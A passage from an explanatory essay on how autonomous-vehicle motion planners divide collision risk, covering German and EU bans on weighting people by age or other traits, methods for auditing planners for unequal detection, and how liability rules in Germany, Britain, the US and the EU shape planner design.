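Driving in the middle puts nearly all the risk on the cyclist, who is less predictable and much easier to hurt, even though the position looks neutral. Total risk is lowest when the vehicle leaves a gap of about 1.4 metres to the cyclist. With a wider gap, the passenger's risk rises by far more than the cyclist's falls.

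Doubling the weight on the cyclist's risk moves the best position only about 3 centimetres further from the cyclist. The forecast of the truck's position has a larger effect. If the truck is weaving slightly and the standard deviation of that forecast rises to 0.3 metres, the best position moves about 13 centimetres towards the cyclist, whose risk roughly triples. The truck driver's poor steering then shifts risk onto the cyclist without any change in the weights. The AV can avoid most of this trade-off by dropping back until the truck has gone, which delays its passenger by a few seconds.

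Road position can also protect someone outside the car. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall (2014) imagines an AV that has stopped near a pedestrian crossing when a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 mph. The AV could escape into the next lane, but the other car might then hit the pedestrian. If the AV stays, it absorbs much of the impact, and its passenger may suffer whiplash. Adding up the harms favours staying, even if the passenger would be paralysed and the pedestrian would otherwise die. Goodall thinks most people would reject that result, and says nobody has defined how much risk a passenger should bear for a stranger. He also asks whether the answer changes if the AV is empty, which it should, because the AV then has no passenger who could be hurt, and only property is at risk on its side.

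### Dividing risk in mixed traffic

Decisions like these also divide risk between people who ride in AVs and people who drive themselves. The philosopher Brian Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that it is wrong for firms to program AVs to systematically put their own occupants first. An AV can use far more data than a human driver in an emergency, so it could consistently shift risk from its occupants to people in ordinary cars. Berkey expects AVs to be a luxury at first, so the rich would get most of the extra safety while poorer drivers bore more of the remaining danger.

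In one of his cases, a bus swerves into an AV's lane on a cliffside road to avoid an animal. If the AV keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of taking all 31 people on board over the cliff. If the AV drives into the rock wall, its one occupant has a 10% risk of death. The expected deaths are about 28 if the AV keeps going and 0.1 if it hits the wall. The case is a strong argument against absolute priority for occupants, but the difference is so large that it doesn't help a firm choose between the second and third rows of the table above.

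The argument from wealth also depends on who uses the vehicles. Berkey anticipates that people may buy single rides instead of cars, but he expects relying on them to cost more than owning an ordinary car, at least for a time. If robotaxis became cheaper than driving, this part of the argument would weaken, but pedestrians and cyclists would still have a strong claim to protection. Berkey notes that the fair division of risk is probably quite different for them, though his chapter concentrates on people in other vehicles.

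He concludes that a firm must not be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that if one firm does so, the others are probably allowed to follow. It therefore matters which firm went first, and this is very hard to find out when cost functions are secret. A firm could favour its passengers without a dramatic rule for emergencies, by keeping its cars a few centimetres further from trucks and closer to bicycles. Goodall warned in 2014 that software could hide excessive self-protection, and suggested that government or the industry test for it.

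### Waymo's account of good driving

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (most of the lead authors work at Waymo) use the word "drivership" for driving that meets what road users expect of each other. They describe three kinds of expectations: empirical (what drivers will do), normative (what drivers ought to do) and "furtherance" (what drivers could do to improve the transport system over time). Drivership is mainly about normative expectations, within what is technically and physically possible. It applies equally to humans and computers, and includes considerate behaviour that has no effect on safety.

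These expectations can conflict outside a school. Parents may know from experience that cars pass the queue at 17 mph and still believe drivers should go slower. They may also think a robotaxi company could do better than human drivers, for example by dropping passengers a street away. Koopman similarly says that Waymo should arguably have avoided school drop-offs altogether while its problems with school buses continued.

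Drivership is closer to Koopman's objection than to Waymo's public defence of the crash. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues write of Bliss's death that one could argue the driver should have anticipated passengers stepping down and slowed before entering the gap. That standard applies to how the driver approached the gap, so a quick reaction after Bliss appeared wouldn't have met it.

But drivership doesn't specify a speed or a distance. The researchers make a similar complaint about ISO 39003, an international standard on AV ethics, under which vehicles should be prepared for other vehicles to appear suddenly and should show respect and kindness. They find its principles laudable but of little practical use. To judge a planner by drivership, someone would have to decide how fast a car may pass a queue outside a school at 8:30 a.m., and parents, passengers and the drivers behind are unlikely to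 agree.

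## Bans on weighing people by personal traits

German and EU law prohibit a planner from weighing people by personal traits such as age or sex when it has to choose whose life to put at risk. Lawmakers thereby rejected one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, which was for sparing the young over the old.

### Germany's 2017 rules

Germany's ban began with a 14-member commission that the country's transport minister appointed in 2016. A former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The rules had no legal force, but parliament later built on them.

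Under rule 5, developers should prevent dilemmas by making vehicles drive defensively, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. If a dangerous situation still arises, rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission knew that rule 7 could lead to a bad outcome, for example if a car avoided a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because current technology could apply it and it would give the right answer in most cases.

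Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't.

A planner seems unable to reduce the number of injuries without trading some victims against others. The commission's answer depends on when the choice is made. Before anyone can know who the victims will be, the commission considers a program that minimises their number to be in everyone's interest, provided that it reduces every road user's risk equally. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. In an actual emergency, it rejects killing one person to save several others.

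The equal-measure condition is very hard to meet. In the earlier fleet example, the wide setting for overtaking cyclists doesn't meet it, because people who never cycle would be worse off. Better brakes might meet it, but most changes to a planner's weights would not.

The members also did not reach full consensus on cases in which several people are already in immediate danger. The report calls it reasonable to choose the course of action that would kill the fewest people, but recommends further study.

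The rule protecting uninvolved people is clearest for a bystander on the pavement, whom an AV may not hit to save its passenger. It is less clear for an oncoming driver, who also creates risk by driving. The duty-of-care principles of D'Amato and colleagues do protect that driver, because they cover anyone who isn't part of the conflict, even if that person is part of the traffic.

### Section 1e, clause by clause

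In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, as amended up to May 2026). Section 1e(2) requires every such vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system, and three clauses describe what the system must do.

Clause (a) requires the system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. It doesn't define harm or specify how to add up harm to different people. A developer could claim to satisfy it with a planner that counts only deaths or with one that counts all serious injuries.

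Clause (b) applies when the vehicle can't avoid harming some legally protected interest. The system must consider how important each interest is, and protecting human life has the highest priority. That is enough to choose between hitting a person and hitting a parked car. But if the priority order were strict, the AV would have to accept almost certainly breaking someone's leg to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, which is the drawback described earlier.

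Clause (c) bans the system from applying any further weighting based on personal characteristics when the vehicle can't avoid endangering one human life or another. Some English translations use "harm" for the German word *Gefährdung*, which means endangerment. The difference matters for a planner because endangerment includes a risk that may never lead to an injury.

The act doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as an unavoidable danger to life. Almost every overtaking manoeuvre puts somebody at slightly more risk, but few people would describe a chance of 1 in 10 million that way. Since a risk-based planner uses the same formula in routine driving and in emergencies, the safest course for a developer is to keep personal traits out of the weights.

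The three clauses have the same wording in the government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), but the definition of a "minimal-risk condition" changed. A driverless vehicle must bring itself into this condition when it has a problem it can't handle. The bill defined it as the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties, and the current act adds the vehicle's own occupants.

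### Legal force in Germany and elsewhere

A vehicle may drive itself on German roads only if it meets the requirements of section 1e, and the manufacturer must formally declare that it does. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a decree that adds the details, obliges the Federal Motor Transport Authority to revoke the approval of vehicles that no longer comply. However, the authority can exempt test vehicles from section 1e.

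The decree comes close to describing a risk-based planner. The vehicle must detect other road users, uninvolved people, animals and objects, predict their movements, weigh the risks to everything the law protects, and carry out a suitable manoeuvre. It must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². Responsibility-Sensitive Safety left such assumptions to regulators. In the earlier example of two cars at 50 km/h, this assumption would increase the safe following distance from 23 to 25 metres.

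Unlike the act, the decree also covers situations in which the vehicle can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's. The vehicle must not give those people less protection than its occupants. Lando Kirchmair, the legal scholar who wrote the book on moral dilemmas with Paulo, reports that this became known as the "Mercedes rule" after a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The selfish planner in Geisslinger's simulations would break the rule, while planners that give everyone equal weight or put people outside the vehicle first would comply.

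EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for EU approval of fully automated vehicles, has very similar provisions. It bans both weighting by personal characteristics and ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. It adds that the strategy for avoiding or mitigating collisions should account for road users' vulnerability. Germany now accepts this EU approval in place of its own operating permit, but the vehicle must still meet the requirements of section 1e.

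| Rule | Legal force | Personal traits | Occupants and other people | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics commission, 2017 | Recommendation | No distinctions | Occupants need not sacrifice themselves, but may not sacrifice uninvolved people | Reducing injuries in general may be justifiable |
| Section 1e, 2021 | Condition for driverless operation in Germany | No weighting when lives are unavoidably at risk | No specific rule | No specific rule |
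| German decree, 2022 | Condition for German approval | Applies section 1e | Others may not rank below occupants | No specific rule |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Condition for EU approval | No weighting when lives are unavoidably at risk | Others may not rank below occupants | No specific rule |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. This standard covers driving as a whole and doesn't settle which differences between people a planner must ignore. Kirchmair found no federal or state rule in the US on choosing between people as of 2023. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to reach a minimal-risk condition if its system fails, but has no provision on such choices.

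### What a planner may still use

None of these rules stops a planner from using speed, mass, distance or angle of impact, since these describe the collision and not the person. A planner can also use separate harm curves for people with and without a vehicle around them, which the EU's sentence on vulnerability supports. Geisslinger and colleagues' discount for responsibility is probably also permitted, because riding through a red light is an action, not a personal characteristic.

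A ban on using age is harder to apply to children. An AV that slows down beside a group of children uses their age to predict that one of them may run into the road. Slowing down protects the children without giving less weight to anyone else's life. The German decree even requires vehicles to recognise and follow special speed requirements near schools and bus stops.

The same prediction can still move risk onto an adult. Suppose an AV has to pass between an adult and a child, with 2 metres of free space to divide between them. The standard deviation of the forecast sideways position is 0.4 metres for the adult and 0.5 for the child, and a collision would do each of them the same harm (these figures are invented). If the car drives in the middle, it has a 0.6% chance of hitting the adult and a 2.3% chance of hitting the child. Total risk is lowest if the car moves 9 centimetres towards the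 adult, which raises the adult's chance of being hit to 1.1% and lowers the child's to 1.5%.

The planner would make the same adjustment for a staggering adult, so it isn't giving the child's life more weight, and the adjustment seems compatible with the ban. Slowing down would be better still, because it reduces the risk to both.

Using age to estimate injuries is more doubtful. Suppose that, at the same impact speed, a 30-year-old has a 20% chance of serious injury and an 80-year-old has a 40% chance. A planner that used accurate injury curves for each age and had to hit one of these two people would always hit the younger one. Its designers could defend this as accounting for vulnerability, which the EU regulation calls for. But the planner would be choosing whom to hit by age, which the ban is meant to prevent, and the regulation doesn't resolve this conflict.

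A cautious developer could use age only in measures that protect everyone, such as a lower speed limit when children are nearby, and use one harm curve for all pedestrians. A single curve would be somewhat less accurate. The planner would underestimate the danger to older people when comparing a close pass with a short delay, unless the developer based the curve on the most fragile pedestrians.

The ban probably doesn't apply to helmets, because a helmet is equipment and not a personal trait. But if a planner accounts for how much a helmet reduces the harm of a collision, the vehicle will pass closer to cyclists who wear one, and in an emergency it will steer towards them. Cyclists who take precautions would then lose part of the benefit to those who don't. The simplest solution is for the planner to ignore helmets.

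The same objection applies in principle to people who buy safer cars, but there the difference in protection is so large that ignoring it would leave cyclists and pedestrians in much greater danger. A developer therefore has to justify each decision to factor in protective equipment separately, by comparing the harm it prevents with the unfairness it creates.

A planner that completely ignored wheelchair use could endanger wheelchair users. The perception software has to recognise a wheelchair user as a person, and the prediction software has to allow for someone who may be unable to mount the kerb to get out of the way. Clause (c) lets the AV use this information to give a wheelchair user more time to cross, but bans it from treating that person's life as worth more or less than anyone else's.

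### The dilemmas the act leaves open

The act bans weighing people by their traits, but it doesn't specify what an AV should do when one trajectory endangers more people than another. It includes neither the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to save as many people as possible.

Suppose an AV can't stop in time. If it continues straight, two pedestrians each have a 30% chance of being killed. If it swerves, one other pedestrian has a 50% chance. A planner that minimises expected deaths swerves, since 0.5 is less than 0.6. A planner that minimises the highest risk to any one person goes straight, and so does one that is forbidden to endanger anyone new. All three reduce harm in some sense, and none uses a personal trait.

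Kirchmair objects that this leaves the decision to manufacturers. He argues that companies have no right to make life-and-death choices for other people, and that the state must make them because Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges it to protect life. A general duty to reduce harm is also too vague for software, so a law meant to govern a planner has to contain numbers.

Kirchmair favours protecting the larger group. He argues that all road users face a similar danger, and that people who didn't know which group they would be in would choose the rule that saves more of them. Choosing at random would kill more people over time, and never swerving would fail to protect the larger group whenever it was in front. He concedes that Article 2 probably neither requires nor forbids such a rule, and that only a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights could settle the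 matter.

The main argument against comparing numbers of lives comes from Article 1 of Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, because the state would have been using the innocent people on board merely as a means of saving others. Most German legal scholars conclude that the law may never weigh one number of lives against another.

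German criminal law treats the trolley problem in much the same way. In a case that Hans Welzel described in 1951, a railway official diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and kills three workers. On the prevailing view, the official acts unlawfully, though a court might excuse the act, because every life has the same rank, killing is worse than failing to rescue, and the workers were safe until the official intervened. If diverting the car were lawful, it would be hard to explain why doctors may not kill one healthy person to provide organs for five patients.

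The ethics commission added that courts judge such an act afterwards, with all the circumstances in view. Excusing one desperate person does not give a company a rule to program into thousands of cars, which is a good reason not to base a planner on the verdict on Welzel's official.

Kirchmair replies that a planner compares probabilities, whereas the law on hijacked planes allowed the deliberate killing of people who were certain to die. He cites the Moscow theatre siege case, in which the European court accepted the use of a dangerous gas against hostage-takers partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. The comparison is imperfect, as he admits, because the gas was also meant to save the hostages, while a pedestrian on the other side of the road gains nothing when an AV swerves.

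The argument from dignity is strongest for someone who was safe until the car turned towards them. It is weaker when everyone is already in danger. In a case the lawyer Josef Kohler described in 1915, for example, a driver can't stop and there are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right. The commission was divided about such cases.

Dignity also doesn't justify the act's silence on whether a vehicle may endanger one person to save two. If this is wrong, the law should forbid manufacturers to program vehicles to do it, as the commission's rule 9 does. If it is permissible, Kirchmair's case for a public decision applies. At present, each manufacturer decides whether to count people when it chooses between a planner that adds up everyone's risk and one that only brakes in its lane.

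### Unequal treatment without a trait in the formula

A planner can obey clause (c) and still put some groups at greater risk, because it can only protect people the perception software has detected. Hölzer describes three sources of unequal treatment. Sensors have physical limits, so small people such as children are harder to detect. Training data may contain too few examples of some groups. And engineers may tune and test the software for average performance, which can hide poor results for a minority.

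Some of these causes are easier to fix than others. Developers can collect more pictures of an underrepresented group or make mistakes on rare cases count more in training, but they can't change a child's size. Hölzer argues that technical limits restrict how far developers can reduce the resulting disadvantage, but don't justify it.

To find such gaps, developers have to record the traits that the planner must ignore. Hölzer points out that unequal treatment may stay hidden unless developers report results separately, for example by skin tone or body size. The ban therefore shouldn't discourage companies from labelling test data by age or skin tone.

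Results from single photographs also need careful interpretation, because an AV sees each person many times. Suppose the software misses 20% of adults and 40% of children in individual images. If its mistakes were independent, it would miss an adult five times in a row in 0.03% of cases and a child in 1%. Both rates are much lower than for single images, but a child would be 32 times as likely to be missed as an adult, instead of twice as likely. The mistakes are not actually independent, because whatever hides a child in one image probably hides the child in the next.

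Lidar measures shape and distance with its own light, so it may help detect people with dark skin whom a camera misses at night. It is less likely to remove a detection gap caused by body size, because fewer laser points land on a small body.

A learned planner can also copy unequal treatment from its training recordings, for example if the drivers gave some pedestrians less room than others. A search of its code would not reveal this unequal treatment.

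According to the bill's gender-equality assessment, the act provides no basis for hidden disadvantages. That may be true of the three clauses, but none of them requires manufacturers to show that their vehicles detect different groups of people equally well.

### How to audit a planner for traits

An auditor can test for these differences by running the repeated simulations suggested earlier for unavoidable collisions and changing only one trait of the person in the scene. The table shows possible results for an AV travelling at 50 km/h as someone crosses its path, based on invented detection distances. The calculation uses the earlier reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 8 m/s² and the same pedestrian curve for everyone.

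| Person crossing | Distance at detection | Speed at impact | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot | 16 m | Stops in time | 0% |
| Adult in a wheelchair | 14 m | 13 km/h | 0.3% |
| Child on foot | 12 m | 24 km/h | 0.9% |

The AV detects the child less than 0.3 seconds later than the adult on foot, but hits the child at almost the speed at which a pedestrian's risk of serious injury reaches 10%. An auditor who looked only at the braking would find no fault, because the AV brakes equally hard for all three. The report therefore needs to include detection distance, braking and the resulting risk.

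A complete audit would separate the possible causes:

1. Run the whole system on simulated sensor data. Keep the person's path, speed and clothing the same, and change only skin tone, apparent age, body size or use of a wheelchair. Repeat the scenes at night and in rain, since an average over all conditions can hide a gap that appears only in the dark.
2. Bypass the sensors and give the planner a perfect list of objects, changing only the label, for example from "adult" to "child". Any remaining difference comes from prediction or planning.
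3. Put two people on either side of the AV in an unavoidable collision, then swap them. If the car always turns left, it is responding to the layout of the road. If it follows one of the people, it is responding to something about them.
4. Repeat the swap with identical movement forecasts and harm estimates for both people. If the car still follows one of them, the planner is probably applying the kind of weighting that clause (c) forbids.

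The auditor needs enough runs to find rare failures. If the system detects one group too late in 1% of runs and another in 2%, the auditor needs about 2,300 independent runs per group for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual significance level. The software may also respond differently to simulated people than to real ones, so the auditor should check important results against recorded footage or with dummies on a test track.

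An AV can meet this audit's standard of equal treatment without driving the same way around everyone. An AV that slows down more for a child than for an adult would pass, as long as this doesn't endanger someone else. It would fail if late detection left the child at greater risk.

German authorities already have the power to carry out such an audit. Under the decree, manufacturers must submit a catalogue of test scenarios with their application and provide access to software and algorithms on request. They also need permission to change an approved vehicle, so the authority could require them to repeat the audit for each new release.

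Hölzer thinks policymakers should decide how large a gap is acceptable. A manufacturer that can't improve its sensors can instead make its vehicles drive more slowly. In the example, an AV travelling at 44 km/h instead of 50 would stop in time for all three people, and the journey would take about 10 seconds longer per kilometre.

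## How liability rules shape the planner's choices

Suppose a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, away from any crossing. An AV swerves to avoid the pedestrian and seriously injures a cyclist riding lawfully in the next lane. The German and EU approval rules don't settle whether this was the right choice. But the cyclist will want compensation, and the rules on who has to pay give the company a reason to design its planner to swerve or not to swerve in such cases.

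### Three kinds of claim

Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The pedestrian was careless, so the cyclist can claim from them, but the pedestrian may have no insurance and little money. The AV's company is negligent only if it was careless too, for example if the car approached too fast or swerved without checking the next lane. If a court finds that swerving was reasonable, the cyclist gets nothing from the company.

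Under strict liability, someone who lawfully creates a risk, for example by keeping a car on the road, pays when the risk leads to an injury, even if they were not careless. Bergmann (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles Liability*, gives the German vehicle keeper's liability as an example.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes. Suppose an AV swerves to avoid a pedestrian and hits a cyclist. The cyclist has to show that the AV was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. That is fairly easy if a sensor failed. It is much harder if the AV worked as its designers intended, because the cyclist then has to argue that the planner should have braked in its lane. If it had, the pedestrian could have argued that it should have swerved. A court that looked only at the crash itself might find against the manufacturer either way, so it needs to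 judge how the planner's rule works across all similar situations.

### Who pays in Germany, Britain and the United States

In Germany, the cyclist can claim from the vehicle's keeper, who is usually the owner or, for a robotaxi, the company that runs it. Under the *Road Traffic Act*, as it stood in July 2021, the cyclist only has to show that the vehicle injured them while it was in operation. The keeper avoids liability only if the accident was caused by force majeure, which wouldn't normally include a pedestrian stepping into the road. If the AV had hit the pedestrian instead, the pedestrian could have made the same claim, but a court would have reduced the damages for their own fault.

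The act protects cyclists better than it protects other motorists. When two motor vehicles collide, neither keeper owes the other anything if the accident was unavoidable even with all due diligence. The keeper of a carefully driven AV may therefore pay less if it swerves into an oncoming car than if it hits a bicycle, though the other car's passengers could still claim damages.

The keeper of a private car doesn't write its cost function. If a product defect caused the crash, the keeper's insurer can recover money from the manufacturer. *Der Weichensteller 4.0* (Wörner, 2019) cites a prediction that such claims will become more important. Until they do, the company that chooses the trade-offs may pay for little of the resulting harm. Robotaxi companies have a stronger incentive to reduce that harm, because they are keepers themselves and often design the planner too.

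In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the automated vehicle's insurer pay the victim first. The victim has to show that an insured vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the vehicle had a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A victim who was partly to blame gets less compensation.

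This rule covers only vehicles with official self-driving status. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a scheme for granting that status and makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. Someone injured by a vehicle outside the scheme has to prove negligence in the usual way.

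In the United States, state law governs most of these claims, and the cyclist usually has to prove negligence or a defect. California's jury instructions, which D'Amato and colleagues cite, require drivers to swerve as well as brake if that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision. Swerving is therefore not negligent in itself, but it may be if the car swerves into a space hidden from its sensors. In design-defect claims, many states require the cyclist to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, once the cyclist has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may instead have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

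Most US states reduce the damages of a victim who was partly at fault. A few, including Alabama and North Carolina, generally deny them altogether. In those states, a company may owe nothing to a jaywalker its car hits, even if the car was also driving badly.

### The EU's new product rules

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, software, including AI, counts as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December, a date that the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected by one day. Cars already on the road by then mostly stay under the old rules, although an update that substantially changes a car can make it count as a new product.

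Germany's parliament passed its version of the directive in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new law covers software and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill before parliament. A directive doesn't by itself give people rights against a private company, so a cyclist in Austria might have to rely on the older law for a while.

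The directive should help the cyclist most with proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If the technology is so complex that the cyclist still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect, showing that one is likely can be enough for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption. The manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, as long as it controls the software.

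Businesses have objected to the cost. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) expects more lawsuits, according to its *Product liability extended*, and told parliament that the government's bill went further on the burden of proof than the directive required. But if the car uses a learned planner, a victim without access to the company's logs and simulations would have almost no way to show what the car could have done instead.

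| Legal route | Whom the cyclist claims from | What the cyclist must prove, besides the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, keeper's liability | The keeper or its insurer | The vehicle caused the injury while in operation |
| Great Britain, 2018 act | The AV's insurer | An insured vehicle with self-driving status caused the accident while driving itself |
| United States, negligence | The company that runs the AV, or another careless party | A lack of reasonable care caused the injury |
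| United States, product liability | The manufacturer | A defect caused the injury |
| EU, new directive | The manufacturer | A defect caused the injury, though a court may presume either point |

### Fewest injuries or smallest payouts

Damages don't rise and fall exactly with injuries, so a planner that minimises expected payouts can choose differently from one that minimises expected injuries. For one possible victim, the expected payout is:

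payout = P × D × (1 − f) × q

P is the probability of a serious injury, D is the full value of the damages, f is the victim's share of the fault, and q is the chance that the victim can prove the claim. The table uses invented figures to show three choices between two manoeuvres. Bold marks the lower probability of injury and the lower payout in each choice.

| What differs | Who may be hurt | P | D | f | q | Expected payout |
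|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Jaywalker, if the AV brakes | 40% | €500,000 | 50% | 100% | **€100,000** |
| | Cyclist, if the AV swerves | **30%** | €500,000 | 0% | 100% | €150,000 |
| Income | High earner on the left | **20%** | €1,300,000 | 0% | 100% | €260,000 |
| | Pensioner on the right | 30% | €300,000 | 0% | 100% | **€90,000** |
| Evidence | Pedestrian whom the AV hits | **10%** | €500,000 | 0% | 100% | €50,000 |
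| | Driver who leaves the road to avoid the AV | 20% | €500,000 | 0% | 20% | **€20,000** |

In the jaywalker case, the planner that minimises injuries swerves and the one that minimises payouts brakes. Their choices differ whenever the jaywalker's share of the fault exceeds 25%. Many people would agree with the second planner's choice because the cyclist did nothing wrong. Its choices in the other two cases are harder to defend, since it accepts a greater chance of injury because the victim earned less or would struggle to prove what happened.

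Local rules of evidence can have a similar effect. D'Amato and colleagues note that Florida courts presume the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent. A planner that minimised payouts would assign a low cost to being hit from behind, and would brake hard more readily than its passengers might like. The rear driver can rebut the presumption by showing that the car in front stopped unexpectedly, which makes hard braking a less attractive strategy.

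A death can cost less in compensation than a serious injury. Under the German *Road Traffic Act*, compensation for a death covers medical treatment, the funeral, support for dependants and the distress of close relatives. A survivor with a spinal injury can claim for a lifetime of care and lost earnings. If a particular death cost €30,000 and a particular disability €3 million (invented figures), a planner that minimised expected payouts would choose a 90% chance of the death over a 1% chance of the disability.

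The act also caps the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per event when an AV is driving itself, twice the usual limit. If a crash injured 30 people on a bus and each had a €500,000 claim, the claims would total €15 million and each person would get two thirds of their claim. The keeper would pay the same €10 million if the crash injured only 20 people, unless the victims could also claim under another law, such as negligence.

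No public evidence shows that any company's planner calculates payouts. The industry documents that Martinho and colleagues studied suggest that companies are interested in low liability, but not that they use a formula to achieve it. A company could still produce similar behaviour without such a formula, for example by adjusting the planner's weights until its predicted insurance claims fell.

A company that wrote down such a formula would be taking a large legal risk in the United States, where juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages of $3.5 million against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank, partly because the company had weighed lives and injuries against its profits. This threat probably discourages companies from writing down such trade-offs more than from making them.

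### How damages bring personal traits back

Income, age and dependants all affect damages, so a planner that minimised payouts would bring back the distinctions that section 1e of the German act excludes when lives are at stake. Even without salary data, a network trained on past claims could learn to leave more room for expensive cars or to drive more cautiously in rich districts, because injuries there had cost more.

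Even fault, which is about conduct, can depend on age. German law generally doesn't hold children under ten responsible for accidents with motor vehicles. If the jaywalker in the table were nine years old, a court wouldn't halve the damages, and the expected payout for braking would rise to €200,000. The planner would then swerve into the cyclist, so its choice would depend on the jaywalker's age even though no engineer had given age a weight.

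The simplest remedy is to give the planner one value for each level of injury, regardless of who is hurt, and to keep real claims data out of its training. The company's accountants can still forecast payouts, but their forecasts shouldn't affect which trajectory the planner chooses. People at the company would still face the incentive when making other decisions, such as which district gets a new software release first.

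### Killing one person to save others

Whether the person who programmed a swerve committed a crime is a separate question from compensation. Wörner considers an AV approaching five teenagers who have run into the road. It can save them only by steering right, which would kill a mother and child.

German criminal law justifies harming an uninvolved person only if the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed. As in Welzel's railway case, saving five people doesn't justify killing two, though a court might excuse a human driver who swerved under extreme pressure. Wörner argues that a programmer has no such excuse, because they make the decision calmly and in advance. On this view, the car has to stay in its lane, a result Wörner calls unsatisfying but lawful. The same reasoning rules out programming a car to save its occupants by killing people who were in no danger.

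Other German lawyers disagree. Wörner reports Eric Hilgendorf's view that a programmer who reduces the danger to everyone, before anyone knows who the victims will be, creates only a risk that society permits. Thomas Weigend argues that the programmer owes each group the same duty not to kill them and can't fulfil both duties, so either choice is lawful, even one made at random. Wörner replies that the programmer can fulfil both by not programming a swerve. In her view, permitted risk covers only the errors that remain after correct programming, such as a car wrongly concluding that it is in a dilemma.

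Wörner's reply to Weigend depends on a distinction between acting and doing nothing. That distinction fits a railway official at a switch better than a motion planner, because a planner has to command braking in the lane just as it has to command a swerve. Her conclusion is easier to defend on the ground that the mother and child were safe until the car turned towards them.

Her example also involves certain deaths, whereas the planner in the jaywalker case compares chances of injury. If braking would probably kill the pedestrian and swerving would at worst bruise the cyclist, the difference might be large enough to justify the swerve even under the strict German test.

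English law has also been reluctant to excuse such killings. In 1884 a court rejected necessity as a defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy to survive. American law allows more weighing of one harm against another. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, which D'Amato and colleagues summarise, jurors consider whether the danger was imminent, whether the defendant had another reasonable way to avoid it, and whether the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. The defendant must also not have intentionally created the danger. Crossing a solid line into an empty lane to avoid a pedestrian easily meets this test. If the car hits someone there, a jury has to compare the two harms.

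So far, prosecutors have had more success against operators than against designers. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, a prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Settlements and enforcement

The best-known injury claims over self-driving vehicles have ended in settlements. In 2018 General Motors settled with a motorcyclist who said one of its test cars had started to change lanes and then moved back into his path. Bergmann uses the case to ask whether companies should pay even when they aren't at fault. General Motors kept the terms private, as did Uber when it settled with relatives of the woman killed in Tempe. In 2024 news outlets reported that the pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had settled for between $8 million and $12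 million.

Cruise also admitted in 2024 that it had given federal investigators a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The case was about the false report, so it didn't establish what the software should have done. None of the settlements set a precedent for how an AV should divide risk between two people.

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that several cars had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the order to construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then paused driverless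 freeway rides in all its markets, as it had after a similar restriction in May. The order remains in place until the company shows that its cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A construction worker whom a car had narrowly missed would have struggled to get a similar restriction from a court, because a near miss rarely leads to damages.

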